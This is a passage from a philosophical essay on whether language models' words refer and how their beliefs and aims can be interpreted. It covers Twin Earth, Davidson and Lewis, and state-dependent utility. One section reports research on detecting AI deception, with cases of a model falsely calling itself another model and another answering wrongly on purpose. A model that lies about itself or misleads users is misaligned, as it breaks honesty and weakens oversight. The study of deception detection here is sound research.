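To adapt the example to language models, suppose that writers on the two planets happen to produce exactly the same texts, none of which mentions chemistry. A laboratory on each planet trains a model on its own planet's texts. Both laboratories start from the same random parameters and process the texts in the same order, so the two models end up with the same weights, $\theta$. They differ only in their histories, $h_E$ on Earth and $h_T$ on Twin Earth. If what a word refers to is a function $R$ of both weights and history, we can have

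$$R(\text{water}, \theta, h_E) = \text{H}_2\text{O}, \qquad R(\text{water}, \theta, h_T) = \text{XYZ}$$

The two models compute the same function, so no prompt can distinguish them. Probes and interventions also give identical results for both. Externalists hold that content depends partly on facts outside the speaker, and on their view the two models use "water" to refer to different liquids.

Each model's word has a definite referent, which an investigator can discover by learning where the training text came from. The behaviour and the weights underdetermine the referent, but it is not indeterminate. Quine's rabbit example is different, because a history of dealings with rabbits is also a history of dealings with rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts, so the history does not settle which of these the word refers to.

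Two planets will never produce identical bodies of text, but the argument requires only that they could. It implies that no method could determine everything a model believes from its weights alone. Chalmers allows for this in his proposal for "thought logging", a continuous record of an AI system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes. He expects that a logging system may need facts about the environment as well as the algorithm.

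### Words with histories

Many people doubt that a text-only model's words refer to anything, since the model has never seen or tasted water and receives only strings of symbols. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that the histories of those strings can make them refer. In their main example, Luke has read one short article about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, a single false sentence crediting him with proving in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. Kurt Gödel proved this, so Luke's only substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel instead. But if Luke texts a friend "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they wouldn't be saying anything about anyone.

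Luke knows almost nothing about Peano, so his knowledge can't explain the difference. Mandelkern and Linzen explain it by the history of the name, since Luke belongs to a speech community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano. Similarly, people who can't tell elms from beeches still say something false if they point at an elm and call it a beech. Putnam thought this is because they defer to experts. A model trained on Luke's article gets the name from the same source as Luke, so its lack of experience with Peano doesn't by itself prevent its word from referring to him.

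Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model belongs to a speech community, though they count its ordinary-seeming conversation as some evidence that it does. They imagine Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. If Izzy learned to write "Get me out of here!" and to converse fairly normally, most people would accept that his words refer to things outside. The example is a good answer to the worry that isolation prevents reference. But Izzy presumably wants to get out, so it doesn't show that a system without wants could join the community.

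In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) argue that researchers who search a network's computations for its contents are mostly looking in the wrong place. They compare this to examining a banknote's threads and molecules to find out why it is valuable. Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that gives a bank customer a credit score of 550. A simple program that checks for primes works by trying divisors, so its code explains why its output is about primes. SmartCredit's calculations don't explain why its output is about credit, and with different training data the same network might have predicted people's favourite films. It assesses credit because programmers trained it to match scores given by human assessors.

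Cappelen and Dever think that theories of human content must be adapted before they apply to AI systems. For example, our ancestors' need to avoid snakes may help explain why one of our visual experiences represents a snake, but AI systems have no such ancestry. They recommend choosing the adaptation that would give interpreters the most knowledge. They propose that a system can use a name to denote the "dominant causal source" of information it received in training.

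This proposal gives no clear answer if a third laboratory trains a model on pooled texts from Earth and Twin Earth. H₂O and XYZ then contribute equally to the model's use of "water", so neither is dominant. The surrounding words are the same on both planets, so they don't favour either liquid. Perhaps "water" refers to both liquids, or perhaps nothing settles what it refers to. Externalism adds facts that can determine content, but doesn't guarantee that they always will.

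### Borrowed words and new names

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, distinguishes theories of how thoughts get their content from theories of how words do. Grindrod doubts that learning to predict text is enough to give a model thoughts about the world, since a model could learn to predict an elaborate artificial language whose words meant nothing. But it may be easier for a model to use words meaningfully than to have thoughts, because the language already exists.

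Grindrod's first account comes from Gareth Evans, who distinguished the producers of a naming practice from its consumers. Producers deal with the named thing directly and can add information about it, while consumers rely on information from others, as everyone alive today does when using the name "Aristotle". A language model would always be a consumer. The Earth model would get the word "water" from people who drink H₂O, and its twin would get it from people who drink XYZ.

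Ruth Millikan's account explains meaning by function. A linguistic form survives because it does something useful for both speakers and hearers, and a use of it has meaning if this function helps explain why someone or something reproduced it. The ants' tracks have no meaning on this account because their shape is a coincidence. Grindrod suggests that a model's words do have meaning, because training makes the model sensitive to the reasons why people used those words where they did. As Grindrod applies them, neither Millikan's account nor Evans's requires the model to intend anything. Evans himself did require speakers to intend to take part in a naming practice, mainly so that we could tell which of several practices they were using.

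In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald examine whether a model could produce meaningful text without beliefs or intentions, as a photocopier does. If a page from a biography of Shakespeare blows into a photocopier, the name on the copy still refers to Shakespeare. A program that picks single words at random from a library also copies meaningful words. But if it happened to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence would mean nothing, because only luck put the words together. Lederman and Mahowald think language models do better than this program because they are sensitive to whether their training text is intelligible. A model that produces intelligible text would have produced gibberish if it had been trained on gibberish.

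New names are harder to explain this way. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for the person and describe the person's life. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who served on the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and died by execution. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, though nobody had used it for him before. Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups of people whose intentions might have given the name its reference, and find a difficulty with each:

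| Whose intentions? | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| People who gave the model feedback in training | Models without such feedback also produce apparently meaningful text. |
| The model's developers | One team might build a model as a chatbot, and another might build the same model only to measure the probabilities of sentences. |
| The user | A random process might happen to generate the same prompt. |
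| The reader | Readers could also find meaning in a sentence that the wind had written in sand. |

Lederman and Mahowald consider the reader's intentions the most promising option, and note that Cappelen and Dever could exclude the wind because nobody learns anything from it. But suppose frogs evolved to make a croak that sounds like "rain" only on nights before rain. People could learn about the weather from the croak, but it still wouldn't be the English word. If interpretationism is true, the model itself may have intentions, and Lederman and Mahowald think this would solve the problem easily.

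The example may threaten the photocopier view less than it seems to. Kripke allowed people to introduce a name by describing its bearer, and the model's description of Marion Starlight consists of old words with their own histories. But introducing a name seems to be a deliberate act, and a photocopier can't act deliberately.

### An argument that the outputs mean nothing

Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a model's words don't inherit meanings either. They have two premises:

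1. An expression has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces it has suitable intentions and other attitudes.
2. Language models don't have these attitudes.

They support the first premise with the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window". Sita says this because she thinks she sees the animal, but the object is a piece of sports equipment. Everyone else can see that, so they take her to mean the equipment. Even so, most people would judge her statement false. Her intention determines what "bat" means, although nobody listening could reasonably have guessed it.

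Their argument from arbitrary conventions extends the premise to words that aren't ambiguous, since a speaker has to connect with one particular set of conventions. Kripke noted that deferring to other people also requires an intention. If I hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to my pet aardvark, I am no longer using it to refer to the emperor. These intentions needn't be conscious. On their account, Sita has the right intention if her thought about the animal explains why she says "bat".

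The argument for the second premise is based on how models work. A model's vocabulary of tokens depends on how often strings of letters occur, so tokens often don't match units of meaning. The token for "bat" gets the same list of numbers, or vector, whether the text is about animals or cricket. The rest of the network only transforms vectors, and a network of the same design could process proteins. Because developers train a model to predict tokens, any implicit beliefs or intentions it has would be about tokens.

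Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people learn from chatbots. They say this happens because readers pretend a competent speaker wrote the text and give it an "ersatz" meaning, which often leads to true beliefs.

One reply, which Grindrod takes from Emma Borg, is that people may have needed intentions to establish a convention without needing a new intention each time they follow it. This helps with "water", but we still can't tell from it which convention for "bat" a speaker is following.

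I think a better reply is to reject the second premise. "Bat" always starts out as the same vector, but the network repeatedly replaces it with others that depend on the surrounding words. Mandelkern and Linzen cite work by Coenen and colleagues on BERT, an early language model, in which the later vectors for an ambiguous word could be grouped by sense. If a vector from the animal group leads a model to write "bat" and then something about wings, this resembles what Hattiangadi and Schoubye say happens in Sita. The resemblance doesn't establish that the model has a thought about flying mammals, but the starting vector is no evidence that it lacks one. The training objective also doesn't show that a model represents only tokens, since animals have come to represent food and predators even though natural selection favours only reproduction.

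Hattiangadi and Schoubye's final argument is close to Twin Earth. They imagine a community that speaks English\*, which has the same grammar as English but completely different meanings. If the statistics of its texts matched ours, a model trained on them would plausibly learn the same weights as a model trained on our texts. They conclude that models aren't sensitive to intelligibility after all. But texts in English\* are intelligible to the people who wrote them. The example shows that we can't tell from the weights *which* meanings the training text had, and an externalist already accepts this. We couldn't tell from Izzy's brain either if his screen had shown him only English\*.

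### Five positions on the twins

In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) sorts the debate into five positions, each of which has a consequence for the two models. The positions differ over inferential semantics, which concerns relations between expressions (if something is a car, it is a vehicle), and referential semantics, which concerns relations between expressions and the world.

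| Position | What "water" refers to in the twin models |
|---|---|
| Models have no semantics | Nothing |
| Models have only inferential semantics | Nothing, though both models draw the same inferences |
| Models also refer, because their internal structure matches the world's | The same thing in both |
| Models also refer, because of their links to a speech community | H₂O in one and XYZ in the other |
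| Only chatbots trained on human feedback refer | Nothing before the feedback, and different liquids after it |

Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree with the view in the first row. Søgaard places Mandelkern and Linzen, Cappelen and Dever, and Lederman and Mahowald in the fourth row, and Grindrod's view fits there too.

Søgaard argues that structure fixes the reference of some words, such as colour words, while links to a community fix the reference of others, such as names. The evidence for structure includes programs that match the vocabularies of two languages without a dictionary, by comparing how the word vectors in each are arranged. But such a program would also match Earth's English "water" with Twin Earth's German "Wasser", because the arrangement identifies the word's role and not the liquid it refers to.

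Søgaard objects to the chatbots-only position by imagining feedback training that leaves a model's weights unchanged, perhaps because they were already optimal. The position implies that the model after training would refer to things but the identical model before training would not, and that their copies would differ in the same way. Søgaard finds this absurd. But if links to a community fix the reference of names, as Søgaard accepts, identical models can differ in content. A genuine banknote and a perfect forgery also differ only in their histories. The oddity in Søgaard's case is that reference depends on training that had no effect.

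Søgaard's objection to relying entirely on links to a community is stronger. A model that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would have the same causal connection to its training text as a good model. So training history can't be enough, and a model must also have learned to use its words in something like the ordinary way. Mandelkern and Linzen allow for this when they suggest that referring with a word may require drawing some of the usual inferences from it.

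### What the twins share

Philosophers call content that depends on a system's surroundings *wide*, and content that any two internally identical systems must share *narrow*. One proposal, which Jerry Fodor developed in *Psychosemantics* (1987), is that narrow content is a function from surroundings to wide content. For "water", we can get it by keeping the weights fixed and letting the history vary:

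$$N_\theta(h) = R(\text{water}, \theta, h)$$

Both twins have this function, which gives H₂O for Earth's history and XYZ for Twin Earth's. In words, it is roughly "the kind of liquid that fills the lakes where the writers lived".

Narrow content is enough to predict what the models will output, but we need wide content to judge whether what they say is true. If someone brings the Earth model to Twin Earth and it describes a local lake as full of water, its statement is false. On an externalist view, it isn't a lie, because the model's belief, if it has one, is about H₂O, just as its statement is. The content of words and beliefs changes together, so the twins are equally sincere.

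Carnap's method, with Chalmers's repair, can reveal some narrow content. The table shows how the twins might answer two questions, compared with a model that applies "water" to anything that looks like water.

| Described case | The twins | The other model |
|---|---|---|
| The liquid in our lakes turns out to have a different composition from what everyone thought. Is it water? | Yes | Yes |
| A liquid on another planet looks like the one in our lakes but has a different composition. Is it water? | No | Yes |

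The answers to the second question show that the twins use "water" for whatever kind of stuff is in the lakes, while the other model uses it for anything that looks like water. Some words have much less narrow content to find. If a model knows nothing that distinguishes elms from beeches, the narrow contents of "elm" and "beech" may differ only in which word's history determines the referent.

Behaviour probably can't fix narrow content completely, since systematically swapping what all the words refer to would leave every answer unchanged. Even logical words have this problem. The rules for "and" let us infer "A and B" from A and B taken together, and either one from "A and B". Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that an electrical circuit that is on only when both its inputs are on has the same structure, although it doesn't join statements. Chalmers also says that use-based theories often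 leave content indeterminate, and he combines them with facts about what perception responds to. A text-only model has no perception to supply such facts.

Models with different weights and identical outputs must have the same narrow content if narrow content consists in how a system would answer questions about described cases. If it depends instead on how the system produces its answers, behaviour may not determine even narrow content.

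## Interpreting Karl: belief, desire and meaning together

What people say depends on both what they believe and what their words mean. In an example of Donald Davidson's, a ketch sails past and a friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls are two-masted sailing boats that differ in where the smaller mast stands. The friend may have misjudged the position of the mast, or may have seen it correctly but use "yawl" to mean a ketch. The friend might also know the right word and want to see whether anyone notices the mistake. To find out what the friend believes about the boat, we have to work out what the friend means by "yawl" and what the friend is trying to do.

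### Davidson's principle of charity

Davidson, a student of Quine's, set out the problem in "Radical Interpretation" (1973) and "Belief and the Basis of Meaning" (1974). An interpreter who doesn't know a speaker's language can't start with detailed information about the speaker's beliefs, because getting it would mostly require understanding what the speaker says. Davidson thought the interpreter could still tell which sentences the speaker holds true. For example, the interpreter might see that Kurt holds "Es regnet" true at noon on Saturday without knowing what the sentence means.

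Kurt holds the sentence true because of what it means and what he believes about the world. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, describe the resulting circle, in which we need to know Kurt's beliefs to work out what he means, and what he means to work out his beliefs. Davidson escaped the circle by holding belief steady while studying meaning. He did this with the principle of charity, which assumes that speakers are mostly consistent and mostly right, as far as the interpreter can judge. If Kurt usually knows whether it is raining, and he holds "Es regnet" true mostly when rain is falling near him, the sentence probably means that it is raining.

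Once we have interpreted many of Kurt's sentences, we can attribute particular mistakes to him. But we can't start by assuming that he is wrong about nearly everything, because "Es regnet" could then mean anything, and we could always invent a false belief to explain why he accepts it.

Davidson accepted that several interpretations might satisfy charity equally well. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, report that he compared them to the Fahrenheit and Centigrade scales, which describe the same temperatures with different numbers. The comparison doesn't fit the yawl example very well, because the two interpretations differ not just in notation but over whether the friend is right about where the mast stands.

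### Lewis's six principles

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, gave the interpreter far more evidence. His subject, like Carnap's German speaker, is called Karl. The interpreter knows every physical fact about Karl, including his movements, the particles in his brain, his history, and how he would have behaved if things had gone differently. From these facts, the interpreter must "solve for the rest", which consists of Karl's beliefs and desires, expressed both in our language and in his, and the meanings of his sentences.

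Lewis knew that nobody could do this in practice. He used the all-knowing interpreter to dramatise the question of how the physical facts make it true that Karl believes one thing and not another. He proposed six principles that a correct solution has to satisfy, at least approximately, and he thought they were part of what everybody knows about people.

| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
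| Charity | Karl believes and wants what we would in his place, given his evidence and upbringing. |
| Rationalization | His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. |
| Truthfulness | He tries to utter sentences only when they are true, and expects the same of the people he talks to. |
| Generativity | The meanings of his sentences follow from a finite and fairly simple set of rules. |
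| Manifestation | What he is disposed to say normally shows what he believes, unless he has a reason to deceive. |
| Triangle | He has the same beliefs and desires whether we state them in his language or in ours. |

Lewis's version of charity allows for understandable errors. If Karl's evidence would have misled us, we should expect that it misled him too. Lewis asks for a single method of learning from experience that would lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to roughly his.

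Lewis thought Davidson relied too much on language. He preferred to begin with everything Karl does, treating his speech as just more bodily movement, and to look for the beliefs and desires that make all of it reasonable. He would work out what Karl's sentences mean only afterwards. Suppose the first step shows that Karl wants to utter "Ionlay!" only when a lion is present, and expects others to do the same. By the principle of truthfulness, the sentence then means that a lion is present. If this order works, we can escape Davidson's circle, because we find out what Karl believes before we interpret his words.

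### What Lewis left indeterminate

Lewis granted Quine that the meanings of whole sentences don't determine the meanings of the words in them. He also expected some indeterminacy when no interpretation satisfies all six principles and several compromises are about equally good. His example is a compulsive thief with confused desires, and it seems right that nothing settles exactly what such a person wants.

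Lewis refused to accept that two interpretations could both fit perfectly and still disagree about Karl's beliefs, his desires or the truth conditions of his sentences. If anyone proved that the known principles allowed this, he wrote, it would prove that "we have not yet found all the constraints". He called this his credo, and it is more a statement of faith than an argument. No example could refute it, since he could always reply that a principle is missing.

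Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, changed the question slightly, from how to interpret Karl alone to how to interpret Karl's kind. He compared people to mass-produced calculators in which a certain hardware state stores a certain number. If that state has an unusual effect in one defective calculator, we still say that the calculator has stored the number, because the state stores that number in others of its type. Similarly, Karl may have a belief that his own behaviour doesn't show, if he is in the state that plays the role of that belief in most people.

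A language model's kind is hard to identify. Two separately trained models can use quite different activation patterns for the same task, so a model's kind may include only copies of its own weights. Lewis allowed for the same possibility in people, if their brains turned out to differ that much.

Lewis is also less firm about ties in the postscripts. If several schemes of interpretation tie for best, he says, Karl's attitudes are indeterminate wherever the schemes conflict. We could then credit Karl only with the attitudes on which the schemes agree or, more daringly, with every attitude that any of them assigns.

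### Two explanations of the same bets

Lewis's preferred order depends on inferring beliefs and desires from behaviour without relying on language. He expected decision theory to help. In decision theory, a rational agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable the agent thinks each one is.

Suppose Karl bets on tomorrow's weather, and his winnings are tokens that he can spend only at a fair that day. A bet pays $x$ tokens if it rains and $y$ tokens if it stays dry. Let $p$ be his credence in rain, and let each token be worth $r$ to him in rain and $d$ in dry weather. The expected utility of the bet is

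$$U(x, y) = p\,r\,x + (1-p)\,d\,y$$

One interpreter gives Karl a credence of 0.5 in rain and thinks he values tokens equally in any weather, so $r = d = 1$. Another gives him a credence of 0.8 and thinks that he doesn't enjoy wet fairs, so that a token is worth only a quarter as much to him in rain ($r = 0.25$, $d = 1$). They calculate

$$U_1 = 0.5x + 0.5y, \qquad U_2 = (0.8 \times 0.25)x + 0.2y = 0.2x + 0.2y$$

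$U_2$ is always 0.4 times $U_1$, so the two interpreters rank every bet in the same order.

| Bet | Expected utility, credence 0.5 | Expected utility, credence 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 tokens whatever the weather | 6 | 2.4 |
| 10 tokens if it rains | 5 | 2 |
| 10 tokens if a fair coin lands heads | 5 | 2 |
| 8 tokens if it stays dry | 4 | 1.6 |

The coin looks like a good test. If Karl thinks rain is more likely than heads, we might expect him to prefer the bet on rain. But the second interpreter predicts that he will be indifferent, because the higher chance of winning exactly makes up for the lower value of tokens in the rain. The same trick works for any credence strictly between 0 and 1, provided that

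$$\frac{r}{d} = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

Economists and statisticians call this the problem of state-dependent utility. In a 1971 letter to the decision theorist Leonard Savage, Robert Aumann described a man whose wife faces a dangerous operation. The man might rather bet on her survival than on a coin toss, even if he thinks the chances are equal, because money would mean little to him if she died. Karni, Schmeidler and Vind (1983) and Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1990) later examined what preferences can reveal about probabilities in such cases.

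Savage could derive a single set of credences from an agent's preferences because he assumed that a prize is worth the same in every state of the world. His theory also requires the agent to have preferences about acts that would produce the same consequence whatever happens. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that many such acts are impossible. For example, no act could have the same consequence whether a meteorite kills everyone or humanity survives for another 200,000 years. Karl could presumably have beliefs without having preferences about such acts.

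Lewis and Davidson both relied on Richard Jeffrey's theory, which doesn't make Savage's assumption. But as Hattiangadi and Stefánsson explain, preferences in Jeffrey's theory generally determine only products of probability and utility. For example, Karl would like a successful career together with snow in London, and he would also like a successful career together with snow in Copenhagen. He may well think one of these more likely, but his preferences can fit his thinking either one more likely.

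This is also a problem for Davidson, because he later used Jeffrey's theory to work out which sentences a speaker holds true. Suppose one way of representing Karl's preferences gives two sentences probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and another reverses them. If Karl holds a sentence true when its probability is above about 0.5, he holds the first sentence true on one representation and the second on the other. The interpreter then has no fixed set of sentences to apply the principle of charity to. James Joyce's version of decision theory avoids the problem by adding facts about which things an agent thinks more likely, but those are among the facts that the interpreter is trying to discover.

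Lewis could answer that choices were never supposed to settle the interpretation on their own. If Karl has seen the same forecast as we have, and it gives an even chance of rain, charity favours assigning him a credence of 0.5 in rain. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson reply that to apply charity, we would already need to know what Karl took the forecast to show and what he believed before he saw it. This is a serious objection to Lewis's preferred method, but he also allowed his all-knowing interpreter to try every complete interpretation and keep those that fit all six principles together. That method requires no prior knowledge of Karl's mind.

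We then have to use charity to choose between the two credences, by assuming that Karl learns from forecasts and enjoys fairs much as we do. That assumption is reasonable for another person but harder to justify for a language model, and anyone who fits credences to a model's decisions has to assume something about how much the model values the outcomes.

### Simple explanations that are wrong

Scientists often choose the simplest theory that fits their data, and we might hope to interpret Karl in the same way. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that simplicity isn't enough to reveal what an agent wants if the agent may be irrational. They represent the agent's behaviour as a policy $\pi$, a rule that determines what it does in every situation. An explanation of the policy has two parts. A reward function $R$ describes what the agent wants, and a planner $m$ describes how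 it turns wants into actions, including any biases:

$$m(R) = \pi$$

Three absurd explanations fit any behaviour. The agent may be perfectly rational and want, at each moment, to do what it does. It may hate what it does and always choose the option it likes least. Or it may want nothing and just follow its policy.

These absurd explanations are also very simple. We can turn any program that computes the policy $\pi$ into one of them by adding a few lines. Any explanation of the policy, including the true one, must contain enough information to compute $\pi$, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program that does so. The absurd explanations are therefore at most a fixed amount longer than the simplest possible explanation. The true explanation of a person's behaviour will probably be longer than the absurd ones, because it has to describe both what the person wants and how people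 reason badly.

Lewis's principles have an advantage here because they require more than simplicity. Charity rules out interpretations on which Karl wants nothing or hates everything he does. Armstrong and Mindermann agreed that an interpreter needs extra assumptions of this sort, and concluded that behaviour alone could never supply them. Their theorem is about explanations of a policy, so it leaves open whether facts about the mechanism that produces the policy would help.

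### When a model says something false

Suppose a developer tells Gemini, Google's language model, in its instructions that it is Qwen, a model made by Alibaba. When a user asks what it is, it answers that it is Qwen. This answer is false, and there are at least three ways to explain it.

| Explanation | What the model believes | What it is trying to do |
|---|---|---|
| It is lying. | It is Gemini. | Make the user believe that it is Qwen |
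| It is playing a role. | It is Gemini. | Play the part that the instructions describe |
| It has changed its belief. | It is Qwen. | Answer truthfully |

As with Karl's bets, different combinations of belief and aim can lead to the same behaviour. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that this is a serious obstacle to detecting deception. To test a detector, researchers need examples that are definitely deceptive and examples that are definitely honest. Smith and colleagues define deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome, so researchers can't label an example without knowing the model's beliefs and aims.

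In their experiments, Gemini kept calling itself Qwen until it faced long questioning with convincing evidence, or contrived prompts like those people use to get around a model's safeguards. Smith and colleagues conclude that the instructions had probably changed its belief. They thought it unlikely that Gemini was just obeying its instructions, because "Pretend you are Qwen" didn't have the same effect. After that instruction, telling the model it could stop role-playing was enough to make it identify itself as Gemini again.

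This comparison is good evidence against ordinary role-play, but it doesn't rule out obedience. The user's permission to stop is relevant if the model was told to "pretend". But if it was simply told "You are Qwen", with no mention of a role, an obedient model might decide that the user has no authority to change what the developer told it to say. A determined liar would also keep up the story, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that questioning may be unreliable in that case. We then have to infer what the model believes from its behaviour in other contexts, without knowing whether it has the same belief there.

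Their other main case comes from MASK, a test of honesty that gives models reasons to say false things. In one scenario, the model is a secret service agent who is guarding documents under the White House and has a security breach to conceal. The President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure, but also described the agent snapping to attention and the adrenaline in his veins. MASK would count the reply as dishonest, while Smith and colleagues think the model was treating the prompt as a writing exercise.

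Smith and colleagues tested this idea by asking several Google models whether they would be likely to receive such prompts in real use. The larger, newer models rated most of the MASK scenarios much less plausible than prompts from real users. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of whoever wrote the prompts, it often suggested an AI safety researcher or an engineer. The questions themselves may have made the model consider whether the scenarios were fictional. The stage directions are better evidence in this respect, since the model wrote them before anyone asked it such questions.

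Another example shows how a longer answer can help. A user asked Gemma, a smaller Google model, a multiple-choice question about viruses, said that the correct answer would help to build a biological weapon, and demanded a single letter. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then added that it was deliberately disrupting the user's plan. A model that wanted to deceive the user would presumably not have said so. Gemma may have been combining its tendency to refuse with the instruction to give one letter, although Smith and colleagues note that it might instead have been trying to deceive the user and been unable to keep the secret.

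### Why a chat model gives less to go on than an animal

We can often work out an agent's beliefs, desires or actions if we know the other two. We usually have a good idea of what animals want. Smith and colleagues point out that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating explain most of what animals do, so we can infer what an animal believes from how it acts.

They give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. We can test this by watching it when the owner is clearly sceptical. If it goes on whining in the same way, it probably isn't taking the owner's beliefs into account. The test works because we are fairly sure the dog wants to go out.

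Nobody has an equally reliable list of what language models want, if they want anything. Training a model to predict text doesn't show that accurate prediction is its goal. So we are often uncertain about both a chat model's beliefs and desires, and have to infer them from its actions.

A language model's actions are mostly utterances. The best evidence that a person is lying is often that they act against what they say. If someone tells us that the ice is safe and then walks around the lake, we have reason to doubt them. If a chat model says that the ice is safe in one conversation and dangerous in another, we have no non-verbal action to compare with the two statements. We can't easily say which of them expresses its belief, or whether the belief changed between conversations.

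Smith and colleagues expect models that act as agents to provide better evidence, since a coding agent might report one thing and do another with its tools. But such behaviour can also have many explanations, including misunderstood instructions and habits from training. They don't think the problem is hopeless, because researchers have identified deception in intelligent animals despite similar difficulties.

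They also accept that some indeterminacy may remain even with good evidence. Someone who has left a keycard at home may have no definite belief about whether it is on the bed, in a coat pocket or somewhere else, and several descriptions of the belief would predict the same behaviour. This indeterminacy is harmless for most purposes, but whether Gemini thinks that it is Qwen is a much larger question.

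### A log of a system's attitudes

Chalmers proposes to interpret AI systems from computational facts, whereas Davidson's interpreter uses only behaviour and Lewis's uses all the physical facts. The computational facts about a neural network include its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history. These would be the main input to Chalmers's thought log.

Chalmers's sample log is from a chess game. It records the goal of winning, a judgment with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. A complete log would be impossible for many systems, because anything that believes $p$ arguably also believes "$p$ or $q$" for every $q$. Chalmers suggests recording only the attitudes that are active at a given time, or letting investigators search for the ones they care about.

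If a network had made Karl's bets, facts about its computation might decide between the two explanations. Suppose the network contains one quantity that rises with dark clouds and bad forecasts, whatever the prize, and another that rises with the value of the prize. If the values of the first quantity for rain and dry weather always added to one, and changing them affected every decision that depended on the weather, we would have good reason to treat them as credences. But a network could instead learn a single number for each combination of weather and prize, equal to the product of probability and utility, and then nothing inside it would give us a reason to choose a credence of 0.5 over one of 0.8.

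Chalmers admits that no existing method comes close to producing a full log. Probes that track whether something is true, for example, apply to belief-like states and don't obviously extend to goals. A log of beliefs alone couldn't show whether the false answer about Qwen was a lie or role-play, because the model would believe that it is Gemini in both cases. The reasoning that many models write out before they answer is already in sentences and sometimes states a goal, but Chalmers notes that it can be an inaccurate or incomplete account of what led to the answer.

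There may also be no single correct log. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, raises this objection, drawing on Quine and Davidson. If a system's attitudes are whatever the best interpretation assigns to it, and several incompatible interpretations are equally good, then the log's contents depend partly on choices the interpreter made beforehand. The abstract concludes that supporters of thought logging must either give up this account of attitudes or defend constraints strict enough to leave only one interpretation.

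The objection doesn't show that any actual AI system has two equally good logs. Chalmers could also take the first option, since he thinks that what a state represents depends on both the information it carries and how the system uses it. He would then have more facts for choosing between logs, although no one has a complete theory of how those facts determine a system's attitudes.

Another response, borrowed from Lewis's postscripts, is to keep only the entries that all the best logs share. This would work well for the keycard, since every log would record that it is somewhere at home. But if the logs differed only on whether the model was trying to deceive the user, this approach would leave out the entry a safety investigator most needs.

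## Inferring one degree of belief from sixteen questions

A model might give a 30% probability that a patient has kidney disease and then turn down a bet that would be favourable at that probability. The model may have no definite degree of belief, or it may have one that one of the two answers expresses badly. Smolin and Wilder asked language models about the same case in sixteen ways and tested whether one number per case, read as a degree of belief, could predict the answers. They had more evidence than the interpreters of Karl's bets, because they also asked for probabilities.

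### The cases and the questions

Each case gives the model some information and names an event that either is or isn't so. There were 500 cases in each of three domains:

- In the medical cases, the model reads the profile of a patient from a US health survey. The event is that the patient has chronic kidney disease.
- Werewolf is a game in which most players try to identify the werewolves hidden among them. The model reads the transcript of a game between language models, as seen by a player who isn't a werewolf. The event is that a certain other player is one.
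- The scientific cases describe social science experiments with two conditions. In one, some people read about rising share prices and others about phone networks, and then everyone rated how blue-collar workers had fared in the past year. The event is that the first condition produces the higher average.

The table gives the medical version of the prompts.

| Kind of prompt | Number | What the model has to do |
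|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1 | State the probability of kidney disease as a number |
| Rough probability | 2 | Choose from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or choose one of five ranges |
| Plain decision | 1 | Recommend screening or not |
| Threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability is at least 5%, 10%, 20% or 33.3% |
| Bet | 4 | Accept or decline a bet that gains 19, 9, 4 or 2 points if the patient is ill and otherwise loses 1 |
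| Cost of error | 4 | Decide on screening if missing a sick patient is 19, 9, 4 or 2 times as costly as screening a healthy one |

The last three kinds match. Someone with credence $p$ who only wants points should accept a bet that gains $r$ and loses 1 when $pr > 1 - p$, which is the same as

$$p > \frac{1}{r+1}$$

A gain of 4 points therefore corresponds to a threshold of 20%, and so does a missed case that is four times as bad as a needless test. A model that responds differently to the three versions is reacting to how the question is framed.

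### From a degree of belief to a bet

Smolin and Wilder assume that each case has a hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief in the event. For each yes-or-no prompt $j$, the probability that the model says yes depends on $z$ alone:

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{yes}_j \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\text{logit}(z), \qquad \text{logit}(z) = \ln\frac{z}{1-z}$$

The logit turns a probability into the logarithm of its odds. The slope $\beta_j$ has to be positive, so a higher degree of belief always makes a yes more likely. The steeper the slope, the more sharply the model switches from no to yes and the less noisy its choices are. The switch occurs where the probability of a yes is one half, at $\text{logit}(z) = -\alpha_j/\beta_j$.

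To take invented numbers, suppose that $z = 0.3$ for some patient and a bet gains 4 points. If the model switches at exactly the right threshold, 0.2, with a slope of 3, then $\alpha_j = -3\,\text{logit}(0.2) = 4.16$. Since $\text{logit}(0.3) = -0.85$, the log odds of accepting are $4.16 - 3 \times 0.85$, or about 1.6, which is a probability of 83%. The same calculation for all four bets gives:

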